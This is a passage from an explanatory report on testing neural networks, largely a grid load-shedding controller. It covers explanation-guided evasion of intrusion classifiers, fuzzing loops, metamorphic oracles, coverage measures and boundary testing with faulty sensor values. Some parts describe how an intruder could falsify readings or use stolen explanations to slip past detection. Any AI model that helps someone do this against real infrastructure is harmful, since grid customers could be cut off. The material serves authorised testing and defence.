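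Results for packets with falsified data were less uniform. The same change cut the support vector machine's detection rate from 88.9 per cent to zero but raised the random forest's from 88.9 to 100 per cent. Sánchez Collado altered the features directly instead of sending altered packets. A real attacker would have to keep each packet valid, for example by giving a correct register address and updating the header when the length changed. The experiment shows that the classifiers were fragile, but not how easily an intruder could exploit them over a network.

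He reports that, across his wider set of experiments, attacks guided by explanations achieved more with fewer changes than unguided ones. He expects the risk to grow as the EU AI Act and similar rules lead operators to produce explanations for auditors and system integrators, because an intruder could steal those explanations. An operator should therefore protect explanations as carefully as other details of its defences.

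The same information can help a defender. SHAP showed that the random forest relied heavily on the address field, which an attacker might change. Sánchez Collado randomised the address for each connection to make the classifier use other evidence. The average influence of payload length rose from 0.002 to 0.014, but that of the address fell only from 0.021 to 0.019. Accuracy on ordinary test data dropped from 99 to 95 per cent. Against inputs crafted to evade detection, the random forest was right in only 13 per cent of cases and the support vector machine in none, so reducing the weakness SHAP had correctly identified did not make the classifiers secure. The dissertation's abstract says the defence significantly improved robustness, but the results on crafted inputs do not support this.

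### Explanations as a guide for testers

If explanations help attackers, they should also help authorised testers find failures sooner. In *XMutant*, Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) compared tests guided by explanations with random changes made by an existing tool, DeepJanus. They tested a film-review classifier, a handwritten-digit classifier and a system that keeps a simulated car in its lane.

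XMutant alters meaningful parts of an input instead of single pixels. For example, it represents a digit as a curve with several control points. An explanation method first produces a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the network. XMutant then picks a control point, favouring those near influential areas, and moves it towards the centre of the nearby influence. If the network still recognises the digit, the process repeats. For driving, the control points define the centre line of the road, and a failure occurs when the car leaves the drivable lanes.

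The table shows the share of starting inputs that had led to a failure after a given number of changes. Each guided figure comes from the explanation method and settings that were most successful at that number of changes.

| System | Number of changes | With explanations | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50 | 64% | 21% |
| Film reviews | 100 | 76% | 32% |
| Handwritten digits | 200 | 77% | 15% |
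| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 99% | 70% |
| Lane keeping | 10 | 87% | 51% |
| Lane keeping | 30 | 95% | 84% |

Guidance helped most when the tester could make only a few attempts, which matters for critical systems because each attempt may require a long simulation. However, the final difference for lane keeping is small. The experiment started from only 55 roads, so the gap between 95 and 84 per cent is about six roads.

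The explanations also helped more at some steps than at others. For digits, most of the gain came from XMutant's choice of direction for moving the control point. When it used the heatmap only to choose the point and moved the point at random, it reached at most 82 per cent after 1,000 changes, compared with 70 per cent for DeepJanus. For driving, the heatmaps evidently helped to locate a difficult stretch of road but not to decide how to bend it, since moving the road towards the side with less influence worked about as well as moving it towards the side with more.

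A generated digit can also change so much that the network is right to give a different answer. Chen and colleagues showed a sample of the failures to ten people, who still recognised a digit in about 90 per cent of XMutant's images but the intended digit in only about 70 per cent. Roughly three in ten of XMutant's reported failures may therefore not have been errors. DeepJanus did worse on both measures, so XMutant still has the advantage, but the table's failure rates for digits are too high.

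Most of the explanation methods in the study required access to the network's gradients or internal values. LIME did not, and for film reviews it matched the best gradient-based method, with both at 76 per cent after 100 changes. But it needed so many queries for each explanation that Chen and colleagues judged it too slow for generating tests. An outside tester can thus get similar guidance per change, but only with many more queries.

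### Choosing a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that an explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful to it. A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user does not know which cases those are.

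She also argues that a readable model can be as accurate as a black box, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. When many different models fit the data almost equally well, she expects some of them to be simple. Finding a simple one can take considerable computing power and expert knowledge.

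Grid measurements are meaningful quantities, so her argument applies more directly to load shedding than to a car's camera, where a single pixel means little. The grid operator could train a neural network and a small decision tree and compare them on the same simulated faults. If the tree performed as well, the operator would have little reason to accept the network's opacity. If the network prevented substantially more blackouts, the operator would have to weigh that benefit against losing a model that engineers can check line by line.

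A readable model, such as a decision tree, would still need a penetration test. If the tree disconnects a district whenever the voltage at substation 12 drops below 90 per cent, an engineer can see that an intruder could cut off the district by falsifying that one reading. But only a test of the installation can show whether the intruder could reach the sensor.

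## How does fuzzing find failures in a neural network?

Fuzzing means sending a program many random or randomly altered inputs and watching for failures. Barton Miller, a computer scientist, set it as a project for his graduate class in 1988, according to the University of Wisconsin. The idea came from a storm that struck while one of the researchers was working from home. Rain on the telephone line added stray characters to his commands, and some basic programs crashed when they should at most have printed an error message.

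*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) tested 88 programs, including editors, compilers and mail software, on seven versions of Unix. It sent each program up to 100,000 random characters. On the six versions it tested widely, between 24.5 and 33.3 per cent of the programs crashed or hung. One bug came from the same programming practice that had created a security hole for the Internet worm, an early self-spreading attack.

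The study needed only a simple oracle. A program failed if it crashed or ran forever, and Miller and colleagues did not check whether the other programs gave correct output.

### Wrong answers instead of crashes

Neural networks rarely crash, because they multiply and add whatever numbers they receive. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compares them with a square-root function, which should report an error when given a negative number. A network that classifies pictures of animals reports no error when it receives a picture of a car, and names an animal anyway. The grid network would likewise turn 400 random numbers into an order, and a tester who watched only for crashes would find nothing wrong.

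Crash tests can still find faults in the software around the network, such as a program that stops when a message arrives incomplete. But some of these faults also cause no crash. Suppose a sensor fails and its software sends the special value "not a number". Standard computer arithmetic carries that value through to the network's score, so the check "is the score above 0.7?" returns false and the controller does nothing.

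### The fuzzing loop

Modern fuzzers build new inputs from old ones. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the loop behind several tools for neural networks. On the grid network it would work as follows:

1. **Choose a seed.** The tester supplies recorded events that the network handled correctly. The fuzzer picks one, favouring those that recently led to something new.
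2. **Mutate it.** The fuzzer changes some readings. If **x** is the seed, **δ** the direction of the change and η its size, the new input is **x̃** = Π(**x** + η**δ**), where Π moves any reading outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit.
3. **Run the network** on **x̃** and record its order.
4. **Apply the oracle** to decide whether the order is wrong.
5. **Keep useful cases.** The fuzzer saves every failure. It also adds **x̃** to the seeds if **x̃** caused a failure or made the network behave in a way that no earlier input had.
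6. **Repeat** until the time runs out.

Because the fuzzer saves useful inputs, small changes can accumulate. A single change to one reading seldom alters an order, but the fuzzer can change a saved input repeatedly until it differs greatly from any recorded event.

The fuzzer can choose the direction **δ** at random, by following gradients or, like XMutant, by following explanations. Random changes easily miss rare combinations of readings, so attackers often use more directed searches.

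The size of the change matters because readings have different units. Suppose the frequency can range from 47 to 52 hertz and the power flow on a line from −400 to 400 megawatts. A step of 1 would cover a fifth of the frequency's range but only 1/800 of the power flow's. Zhang and Sui therefore make each step a fixed share of the permitted range. With a share of 10 per cent, the frequency moves by 0.5 hertz and the flow by 80 megawatts.

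One fuzzer processes many inputs at once. In tests on six image classifiers, this raised the number of inputs per second by a factor of up to 40. The fuzzer found only four times as many violations as a conventional one in the same time, so extra speed evidently brings diminishing returns.

The loop above treats each set of 400 readings separately. Finding failures that depend on a sequence of events requires a fuzzer that alters whole sequences, usually in a simulator.

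### Judging an answer when nobody knows the right one

A fuzzer may produce thousands of inputs an hour, far more than engineers could label. Engineers can check the outputs for many of these inputs without knowing the correct answers by using a metamorphic relation, which states how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. For example, few people know the sine of 1.234, but sin(*x*) always equals sin(π − *x*). If a program gives clearly different results for 1.234 and π − 1.234, at least one result is wrong.

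The grid tester can use a similar rule. In one recorded event, a power station has failed, the frequency has fallen to 49.0 hertz, and the network orders the disconnection of 40 megawatts. Nobody knows whether 40 is the right amount. The tester lowers all the frequency readings by 0.2 hertz and leaves everything else the same, including how fast the frequency is falling. The grid is now closer to collapse, so the network should disconnect at least as much as before:

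shed(**x̃**) ≥ shed(**x**)

If the network now orders only 25 megawatts, at least one of its two orders is wrong. The tester has found a fault without working out the correct amount for either case.

Defining a correct relation takes knowledge of power systems. A grid at 48.8 hertz that is recovering may need less load shedding than one at 49.0 hertz that is deteriorating fast, so a tester who let the rate of change vary would report false alarms. The relation also misses faults that affect both orders. For example, a network that never disconnected anything would pass every time.

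Other relations require the output to stay the same. DeepHunter, a fuzzer for image classifiers, shifts or rotates pictures and changes their pixel values on the assumption that the correct label does not change. The grid tester could add noise smaller than the known error of the instruments and expect the network to give the same order. However, the network has to switch from "do nothing" to "disconnect" somewhere, and close to that point even a tiny change can rightly alter the order. *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan) avoids this problem by ignoring any test input that lies close to two known examples with different correct answers.

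A tester can also look for inputs on which several networks disagree, as the early testing tool DeepXplore did. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) use both disagreement between two networks and a change in a single network's answer as oracles. They treat a changed answer as a sign of instability, not as a proven error.

| Oracle | What the tester needs | Failure it can detect | Failure it can miss |
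|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or hang | Nothing more | An incomplete message stops the controller | Any wrong order |
| Stated rule | A rule that applies to every input | The network disconnects a hospital while supply exceeds demand | A bad order that the rule does not cover |
| Metamorphic relation | Two related inputs | The network disconnects less at a lower frequency | The network never disconnects anything |
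| Comparison | A second network for the same task | One network disconnects customers and the other does not | Both learned the same mistake |

Choosing among these rules usually requires expert knowledge of the application, according to the Lamarr Institute's *Fuzzy testing for AI systems*. Some of the time saved on labelling therefore goes into finding rules that engineers can trust.

### Neuron coverage

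A fuzzer also needs a way to tell whether an input has produced new behaviour. For ordinary software, testers count the lines or branches of code that their tests have run, since a test cannot reveal a fault in code that it never runs. A network performs much the same arithmetic for every input, so researchers look instead at its neurons, small units that each pass on one number, called an activation.

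Neuron coverage, which DeepXplore introduced, is the share of neurons whose activation has exceeded a threshold *t* for at least one test input. For a set of tests *T* and a network with neurons *N*,

NC(*T*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : *aₙ*(**x**) > *t* for some **x** ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|

where *aₙ*(**x**) is the activation of neuron *n* for input **x**. A neuron that has exceeded the threshold once adds nothing more. K-multisection coverage asks for more variety. It takes the range of each neuron's activation on the training data, divides it into *k* equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests have reached:

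kMNC(*T*) = Σ (sections of neuron *n* reached by *T*) / (*k* · |*N*|)

To illustrate the difference, suppose that a network has four neurons, that each neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 1 during training, that the threshold is 0.5 and that *k* is 10.

| Neuron | Activation for input A | Activation for input B | Above 0.5 at least once | Sections reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | Yes | 2 |
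| 2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.35 | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.45 | No | 2 |

Two inputs bring neuron coverage to 75 per cent but reach only 8 of the 40 sections, or 20 per cent.

DeepHunter can use either neuron coverage or k-multisection coverage to decide which inputs to keep. TensorFuzz, another early fuzzer, instead uses an approximate nearest-neighbour search to look for inputs whose effect on the network is unlike that of earlier ones, according to Zhang and Sui. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot calculate either coverage measure, since both require the network's activations.

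### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The comparison with program code is imperfect because nobody assigns a neuron to a particular case, as programmers do with a branch of code. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) cites *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) among the work that questions whether such measures can assess test data.

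*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) tests whether sets of test images with higher coverage reveal more faults. It uses 60 random sets at each of several sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. It groups similar errors into clusters and counts each cluster as one fault, because a hundred wrong answers may have the same cause.

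To check this method, they retrained a network on most of the images in one cluster. It then classified 67 per cent of the remaining images in that cluster correctly, but only 28 per cent of those in other clusters. A second network gave similar results. The clusters therefore correspond roughly to separate faults.

For four of the networks, neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage each had a statistically significant correlation with the number of faults in only 2 of 20 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about one. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also point out that researchers had mostly validated coverage measures with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause errors. Earlier studies had found that coverage rose with the number of errors on these inputs but not on natural ones.

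Their alternative measures how much the inputs differ from each other. Each image becomes a list of numbers, its features, and the lists form the rows of a matrix *V*. The geometric diversity of a set *S* is

G(*S*) = det(*V V*ᵀ)

which equals the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two inputs with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the result is 1. If the second input has features (0.9, 0.1), it is almost a copy of the first, and the result drops to 0.01. Two identical inputs give 0.

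The features came from VGG-16, a separate network trained on a large collection of photographs, so a tester could calculate the diversity of a set without running the network under test. In the same 20 comparisons, the rank correlation between diversity and faults was between 0.25 and 0.39, where 1 would mean that both ranked the sets identically. These correlations are stronger than those for coverage but still weak, since even 0.39 accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in the rankings.

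A grid tester would have to replace VGG-16, which was built for photographs, and could use the 400 readings, scaled to a common range, as features instead. The determinant is zero for any set with more inputs than features, so the tester could compare at most 400 events at a time. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested only images, so it is unknown whether diversity would predict faults in grid data.

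Later work has not settled the question. Vekariya and colleagues report that a 2026 review also found a problem with a newer criterion, which takes the distribution of activations into account. Its value could change considerably with the order of the test data, although the order does not affect which faults the tests reveal. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers and listed the relation between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

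### FuzzInsight: which seeds and which measure?

Vekariya and colleagues studied how to set up a fuzzer when time is short. They tested 84 setups, combining three ways of choosing seeds with seven coverage criteria on four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and 100 classes of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-100). Each run started with all the test images that the network had classified correctly and lasted up to 15,000 rounds. The mutations imitated changes in lighting, weather, focus and movement.

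The ways of choosing seeds differ in how strongly they favour recent successes:

- The TensorFuzz strategy draws at random from six candidates, of which five are the newest inputs in the queue. At least five in six draws therefore go to recent inputs.
- The DeepHunter strategy lowers an input's chance of selection each time the fuzzer mutates it. However, it counts every mutated copy separately, so the descendants of one image can still take up much of the time.
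- Equalized Sampling, which Vekariya and colleagues propose, counts all mutations that go back to the same original image and skips that image's descendants once the count passes 100.

On average, 77.58 per cent of the original images led to at least one failure with Equalized Sampling, compared with 64.61 per cent with the DeepHunter strategy and 6.99 per cent with the TensorFuzz strategy.

The share of images used varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Equalized Sampling used up to 99.4 per cent of the images on CIFAR-100 but only 48.8 per cent on house numbers, hardly more than DeepHunter's 48.1. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many house numbers failed to produce new coverage. The limit of 15,000 rounds may also have contributed, because if each round draws one seed, the fuzzer could use at most 62 per cent of the 24,166 starting house numbers.

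The seven criteria fall into two groups according to the values they use.

| Criterion | Values it uses | What counts as progress |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | All neurons | A neuron exceeds the threshold for the first time |
| K-multisection coverage | All neurons | An activation reaches a new section of its training range |
| Neuron boundary coverage | All neurons | An activation reaches a new section outside its training range |
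| Likelihood-based surprise | A late layer | The input moves to where training examples are rarer |
| Distance-based surprise | A late layer | The input moves away from the nearest training example of its class, relative to the gap between classes |
| Mahalanobis surprise | A late layer | The input moves away from the centre of its class, allowing for the usual variation |
| Latent space class dispersion | A late layer | The input moves away from the centre of its class |

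Latent space class dispersion was the fastest, averaging about 128 minutes per dataset. Likelihood-based surprise took 148 minutes and Mahalanobis surprise 152. Neuron coverage took more than 18 hours, and k-multisection coverage, the slowest, took 2 days, 4 hours and 29 minutes. The gap grew with the size of the network, because k-multisection coverage tracked 1,500 sections for every neuron. On CIFAR-100 it took six and a half days, compared with 126 minutes for class dispersion.

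The slow criteria took more time but improved the results little. Fuzzing guided by class dispersion reached 79.8 per cent k-multisection coverage on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.8 per cent for fuzzing guided by k-multisection coverage itself. But every setup used a coverage criterion, so the study does not show whether a fuzzer without one would have done as well.

Vekariya and colleagues also retrained the networks on the failures, which raised average accuracy on unseen altered images from 2.8 to 80.4 per cent. The choice of seeds affected the results more than the choice of criterion, which made little difference. On CIFAR-100, retraining raised accuracy on such images by 84 percentage points with Equalized Sampling but by only 24 with the TensorFuzz strategy, which also lowered accuracy on the original test images by 43 points. However, the same kinds of mutation produced the altered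 images for both training and testing, so the gains do not show that the networks could withstand other changes.

For the grid operator, the results suggest starting from a wide range of recorded events and limiting the time spent on each. They are less helpful to a tester who works strictly from outside, because the fast criteria compare values from the network's final layer, before it picks an answer, with values for the training data. A tester who receives only the order "disconnect" has neither set of values. The experiments also used only images. Fog and motion blur have no counterpart in a list of voltages, so a grid tester would need other mutations, such as a drifting sensor, a delayed reading or a sudden rise in demand. The timings and percentages could also be quite different for plant measurements.

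### Failures on inputs that cannot occur

A fuzzer can report a failure that does not matter because the input makes no sense or because the correct answer has changed too, as with some of XMutant's digits. Riccio and Tonella measured both problems by running five test generators on image classifiers and asking 220 people to label the resulting images. They counted an image as valid if people could recognise it as something from the task, such as a digit.

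Two automated validators accepted 84 per cent of the generated images and agreed with people in 78 per cent of cases. But a valid image does not always keep its original label. The generators started with pictures of the digit 5 and treated any other answer from the network as an error. On average, people still saw a 5 in only 38 per cent of the valid house-number images. People accepted 90 per cent of the images made by one generator, Sinvad, but only 9 per cent of those had kept the original digit.

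How often fuzzed images kept their original label depended heavily on the method and the data. DLFuzz, which makes slight changes to pixels, preserved the label in 99 per cent of valid handwritten digits but in only 50 per cent of valid house numbers. A tester therefore has to check a sample from each campaign, because no single correction to the failure count would suit them all.

The automated validators also make mistakes. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If the rebuilt image is a poor match, the validator rejects the original as unlike the training data. On house numbers, the validators rejected all or nearly all the images from DeepJanus, which were black and white, although people recognised digits in 61 per cent of them. On more varied photographs, they accepted every image from Sinvad, while people rejected 40 per cent as meaningless.

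A severe fault looks very unlike normal operation, so a validator trained on everyday grid data might discard inputs from the emergencies that the load-shedding network has to handle.

Physical laws can filter grid readings more reliably than people, who cannot judge 400 readings at a glance as they can a digit. The simplest constraint sets a lower and an upper limit for each reading. Downing and Bultan apply such limits to pixel values and suggest them for physical measurements that cannot be negative. When an input fell outside the limits, they found more faults by moving the offending value to the nearest limit, as Π does in the fuzzing loop, than by rejecting the input. Rejection keeps the sampling even but wastes many attempts.

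Limits on single readings do not catch impossible combinations. Suppose one line brings 120 megawatts into a substation and two others carry away 70 and 50. A fuzzer changes the 70 to 90. Each reading is still plausible, but 140 megawatts now leave the substation and only 120 enter. The tester can require the flows to balance within the accuracy of the meters:

|Σ flow in − Σ flow out| ≤ ε

With an ε of 2 megawatts, the altered input fails the check. If the fuzzer also changes the 50 to 30, it passes.

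Random changes to 400 readings would almost always break some balance of this kind, so a tester who only rejected bad inputs would discard nearly all of them. Mutating the causes of the readings is more efficient. The fuzzer could raise the demand in one town or disconnect a line, then use a power-flow program to calculate all 400 readings, which would agree with each other. DeepJanus and XMutant similarly alter a digit's curve instead of its pixels. The method depends on the quality of the underlying model, and Riccio and Tonella found no suitable model for complex photographs, but engineers already have such models for power grids.

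However, if the controller never checks whether the flows balance, an intruder who controls one meter can send the physically impossible reading of 90 megawatts, and a broken meter could do the same by accident. Riccio and Tonella similarly describe generators that alter pixels directly as more relevant to security than to ordinary functional testing. The grid tester therefore needs one filter for security testing and another for functional testing.

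| Altered input | Could a working grid produce it? | Could an intruder send it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of 9,000 hertz | No | Only if the controller accepts readings outside the normal range |
| One flow changed from 70 to 90 megawatts | No | Yes, with control of one meter, if nothing checks the balance |
| Two flows changed so that they still balance | Yes, if the rest of the grid agrees | Yes, with control of both meters, unless other readings expose the change |

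A tester who applied only the physical filter would discard the 90-megawatt case, even though it might be the easiest attack to carry out. In a penetration test, the filter should reproduce the checks that the installed controller performs, and the tester has to confirm by experiment that those checks work.

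## What do extreme and nearby values reveal?

A fuzzer makes most of its choices at random. Tjoa and colleagues also recommended testing extreme values and values close to known inputs. They did not explain how to choose these values, but testers of ordinary software have long had rules for doing so.

### Testing at the limits

Boundary value analysis tests a program at and around the limits of each input, where programmers often make mistakes. Suppose a relay must disconnect customers when the frequency is 49.0 hertz or lower, but the programmer wrote "lower than 49.0". If the meter reports hundredths of a hertz between 47 and 52, only one of its 501 possible readings, 49.00, exposes the mistake. Random testing would take about 500 attempts on average to find it, while a tester using boundary value analysis would try it at once.

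*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic method, which tests five values per input: the minimum, the value just above it, an ordinary value, the value just below the maximum, and the maximum. A function with two inputs then needs 5² = 25 tests. The grid network has 400 inputs and would need 5⁴⁰⁰, or about 10²⁸⁰, tests.

A tester can instead change one reading at a time and leave the others at ordinary values, which takes only 1,601 tests. Changing every pair of readings takes another 1.3 million tests, or a day and a half at the network's pace of ten orders a second. Stopping at pairs is sensible, at least for ordinary software. Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues report in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (2018) that single values and pairs cause many of the errors at such software's interfaces.

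Neural networks are still worth testing at the limits of their input range because their errors can be largest there, even though nobody writes comparisons such as "lower than 49.0" into them. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) studied networks that predict the cheapest generator settings within a grid's limits. They used the networks' weights to calculate the worst possible errors in grids of up to 300 buses. These errors occurred at the boundaries of the input range used in training and were up to ten times as large as conventional methods had suggested. The errors shrank when the networks were trained on a wider range of inputs than they would later need.

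A black-box tester should therefore ask the developer for the limits of the training data as well as those of the sensors.

### What a faulty sensor can send

Robustness testing checks whether a system still works correctly when its inputs are invalid or its environment is under stress. An early example, the Ballista project, tested 30 systems, including several versions of Windows. It took exceptional values from a short list, such as the largest whole number or "not a number", and mixed them with ordinary ones so that one bad value would not hide the effect of another. Most of the systems mishandled more than 10 per cent of the tests. Ballista also found 57 functions that could crash a whole operating system with a single call.

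A list for sensors would include the limits of the range, values just beyond them, and the typical products of broken equipment. The following invented controller shows what such values can do. It reads the loading *x* of one power line, as a percentage of the line's capacity, and orders the disconnection of

shed(*x*) = 0.5 · max(0, *x* − 40) − 0.4 · max(0, *x* − 90)

megawatts. Its developers trained it on loadings from 0 to 100 per cent. At 100 per cent it sheds 30 − 4 = 26 megawatts. The meter can measure up to 120 per cent, and the last column of the table shows whether a check that accepts only values from 0 to 120 would stop the reading.

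| What goes wrong | True loading | Value received | Order in MW | Does the range check stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 26 | No |
| Reading has frozen | 100 | 60 | 10 | No |
| Message is missing and software inserts zero | 100 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Sensor sends a fraction | 100 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Meter has reached its limit | 150 | 120 | 28 | No |
| Sensor sends hundredths of a per cent | 100 | 10,000 | 1,016 | Yes |
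| Meter sends the 16-bit fault value | 100 | 65,535 | 6,569.5 | Yes |
| Meter sends "not a number" | 100 | Not a number | Depends on the software | Depends on how the programmer wrote it |

The fault value, the largest number that fits in 16 bits, produces an order equal to the output of about five large nuclear reactors. The range check stops it easily. But the check accepts the frozen reading, the inserted zero and the fraction, all of which lead the controller to do too little for a fully loaded line. To find these faults, a tester has to compare each reading with earlier ones or with those from other instruments.

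The last row depends on how the range check is written. Comparisons with "not a number" come out false, so a check that rejects a reading "if it is below 0 or above 120" lets this value through, while one that accepts a reading only "if it is at least 0 and at most 120" stops it. The two checks treat every real number identically, so only a test with "not a number" can distinguish them.

The limits also need thought, because a check that accepted only the training range of 0 to 100 would discard every reading from an overloaded line, just when the operator needs the controller most.

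### Why the order keeps growing

The function max(0, *t*) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is a common building block of neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Above a loading of 90 per cent, both units in the invented controller are active, and the formula simplifies to 0.1*x* + 16. There are no other units to change the slope, so the line continues at the same slope indefinitely.

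Large ReLU networks behave in the same way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the fact that such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and applies a single formula, *V***x** + **a**, within each. The outermost regions are unbounded, and an input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters one of them and stays there.

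For a network that chooses between options, this makes the confidence score misleading. Suppose the score for "disconnect" leads the score for "do nothing" by *d* = 0.02*x* − 1. The network's confidence in "disconnect" is then

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

This gives 73 per cent at a loading of 100, 99.9 per cent at 400, and almost 100 per cent at 65,535. A rule that sent doubtful cases to an engineer would let the fault value through, because it gets the highest confidence. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a very mild condition, confidence approaches 100 per cent in almost every direction as inputs grow without limit. The theorem does not apply directly to inputs with a fixed range, such as pixels or the inputs to a grid controller with a strict range check.

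A network can also respond too weakly when it extrapolates. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that ReLU networks become linear almost immediately outside the training range, and can match the correct answer there only if it is also nearly linear. Suppose a better meter reports a real loading of 150 per cent on a 200-megawatt line. The line is carrying 100 megawatts too much, but the controller sheds only 31. A tester who watched only for absurdly large orders would miss this one because it looks unremarkable.

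Smoother activation functions do not necessarily help. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found that a network built with GELUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU, also diverged from the correct values on both sides of its training range.

Developers can reduce false confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class to the network that comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data. A tester can check whether this works by raising one reading step by step and noting when, if ever, the network stops assigning the input to one of the original classes. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, formally verified that networks for grids of up to 793 buses keep their worst violations within calculated bounds, but these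 guarantees hold only for a stated range of inputs.

### Legal values in an impossible combination

A network can also leave familiar territory while every reading stays within its range. Suppose a second line runs parallel to the first, and its loading *y* never differed from *x* by more than 5 percentage points in the training data. The controller contains one more unit, which adds

2 · max(0, *x* − *y* − 10)

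megawatts to the order. This unit was never active during training. Because training corrects a unit only through examples that activate it, the unit may still have the random values it started with. If *x* is 100 and *y* is 0, it adds 180 megawatts, and the controller sheds 206 instead of 26.

The range check accepts both readings. If the second line is in service with its breakers closed, it cannot have zero loading beside a fully loaded neighbour, and a check that compares the two lines would reject the readings. But a fault may have disconnected the second line. The combination is then rare but genuine, so the comparison check has to accept it, and the controller's order is just as wrong. A tester therefore needs to try the combination with the breakers closed, to test the check, and with the breakers open, to test the network.

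### Seventeen robots and vehicles

Over five years, Hutchison and colleagues used a tool called ASTAA to test how 17 real systems handled exceptional values. The systems included humanoid robots, industrial arms, robotics libraries, and unmanned aircraft, ships and ground vehicles. ASTAA intercepts messages between the parts of a running system and changes selected fields. For example, it might replace a vehicle's measured speed with "not a number" for two seconds. Because the other messages are real, the machine can start normally and respond to its surroundings. ASTAA checks for crashes and for breaches of safety rules, such as movement after someone has pressed the emergency stop.

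The team found hundreds of bugs and analysed more than 150 from 11 projects. One bad value in one field was enough to trigger 42 per cent of them, which supports testing one reading at a time first. However, of the 133 bugs for which the team could determine this, 74 appeared only if the system also received suitable normal messages before or after the bad one. One vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, because the software compared a negative speed with a positive limit.

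Crashes and hangs accounted for about 69 per cent of the bugs, but many of the systems had no written safety rules for ASTAA to test against. In one system that had them, 64 per cent of the bugs broke a rule without causing a crash or hang. One robot compared its current speed with the limit, received "not a number", treated the speed as within the limit, and kept accelerating.

The team also judged which bugs a check on incoming data would have prevented. Checks on single values would have stopped 58, checks that values agree with each other would have stopped another 40, and only 14 would have escaped both. The range check's weakness therefore matters in practice, although some of the disagreements concerned data formats rather than physical impossibilities. For example, an array's stated size did not match its height and width.

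Most of the systems were prototypes, and the team did not compare ASTAA with other testing methods. The team also did not report separate figures for learned components, so the results are better evidence about the software that surrounds a neural network than about the network itself. That software can still do serious damage. ASTAA found that one robot arm would accept an unlimited negative angle and could hit its own base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible. A few weeks later they triggered the bug by accident, and the arm badly damaged an expensive tool.

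Lanigan, Sample and colleagues later developed a method that can help settle such disputes. It starts with a bug inside one component and works outwards to determine whether a message from outside the system can trigger the bug.

Newer work on military vehicles suggests that a harmful value need not look unusual. In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026) simulated a vehicle following another in a convoy. They falsified its GPS position using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful tests. An offset of only 1.1 metres, combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second, caused a failure, and a range check would not reject such positions. They report that the search found many more failure conditions than random changes did, but their abstract gives no count.

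### Searching for pairs of similar inputs

Testers use nearby values to look for two similar inputs that receive different decisions. For a single reading, the simplest search is to halve the gap. If the controller does nothing at a loading of 60 per cent and disconnects customers at 80, the tester tries 70, keeps the half in which the decision changes, and repeats. Ten steps narrow the gap from 20 percentage points to about 0.02. This search finds only one point where the decision changes, but in a network with 400 inputs such points form a surface.

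DeepJanus (Riccio and Tonella, 2020, *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*) is designed to map this surface. It starts with two copies of an input that the system handles correctly, changes one copy, and gives each a score *e* that is positive for correct behaviour and negative for a failure. For a car, *e* is half the width of the lane minus the car's distance from the centre. The search reduces the product *e*₁ · *e*₂ until it turns negative, meaning one input succeeds and the other fails. It also favours pairs of inputs that are close to each other but far from pairs already found, so that the results spread along the whole surface.

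Mimicry, the tool that Weißl and colleagues developed, aims at a particular boundary. If a network thinks that an image most likely shows a 5 and next most likely a 6, Mimicry generates an image of a 6 and blends its features into the 5. It tries to minimise

|*p*₁ − *p*₂| / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the network's probabilities for the two digits. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 give 0.89, while 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02, which is almost on the boundary.

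Weißl and colleagues call Mimicry a black-box tool, but it needs these probabilities and a separate image generator trained on similar data. The halving method needs only the decisions.

### When does a pair show a fault?

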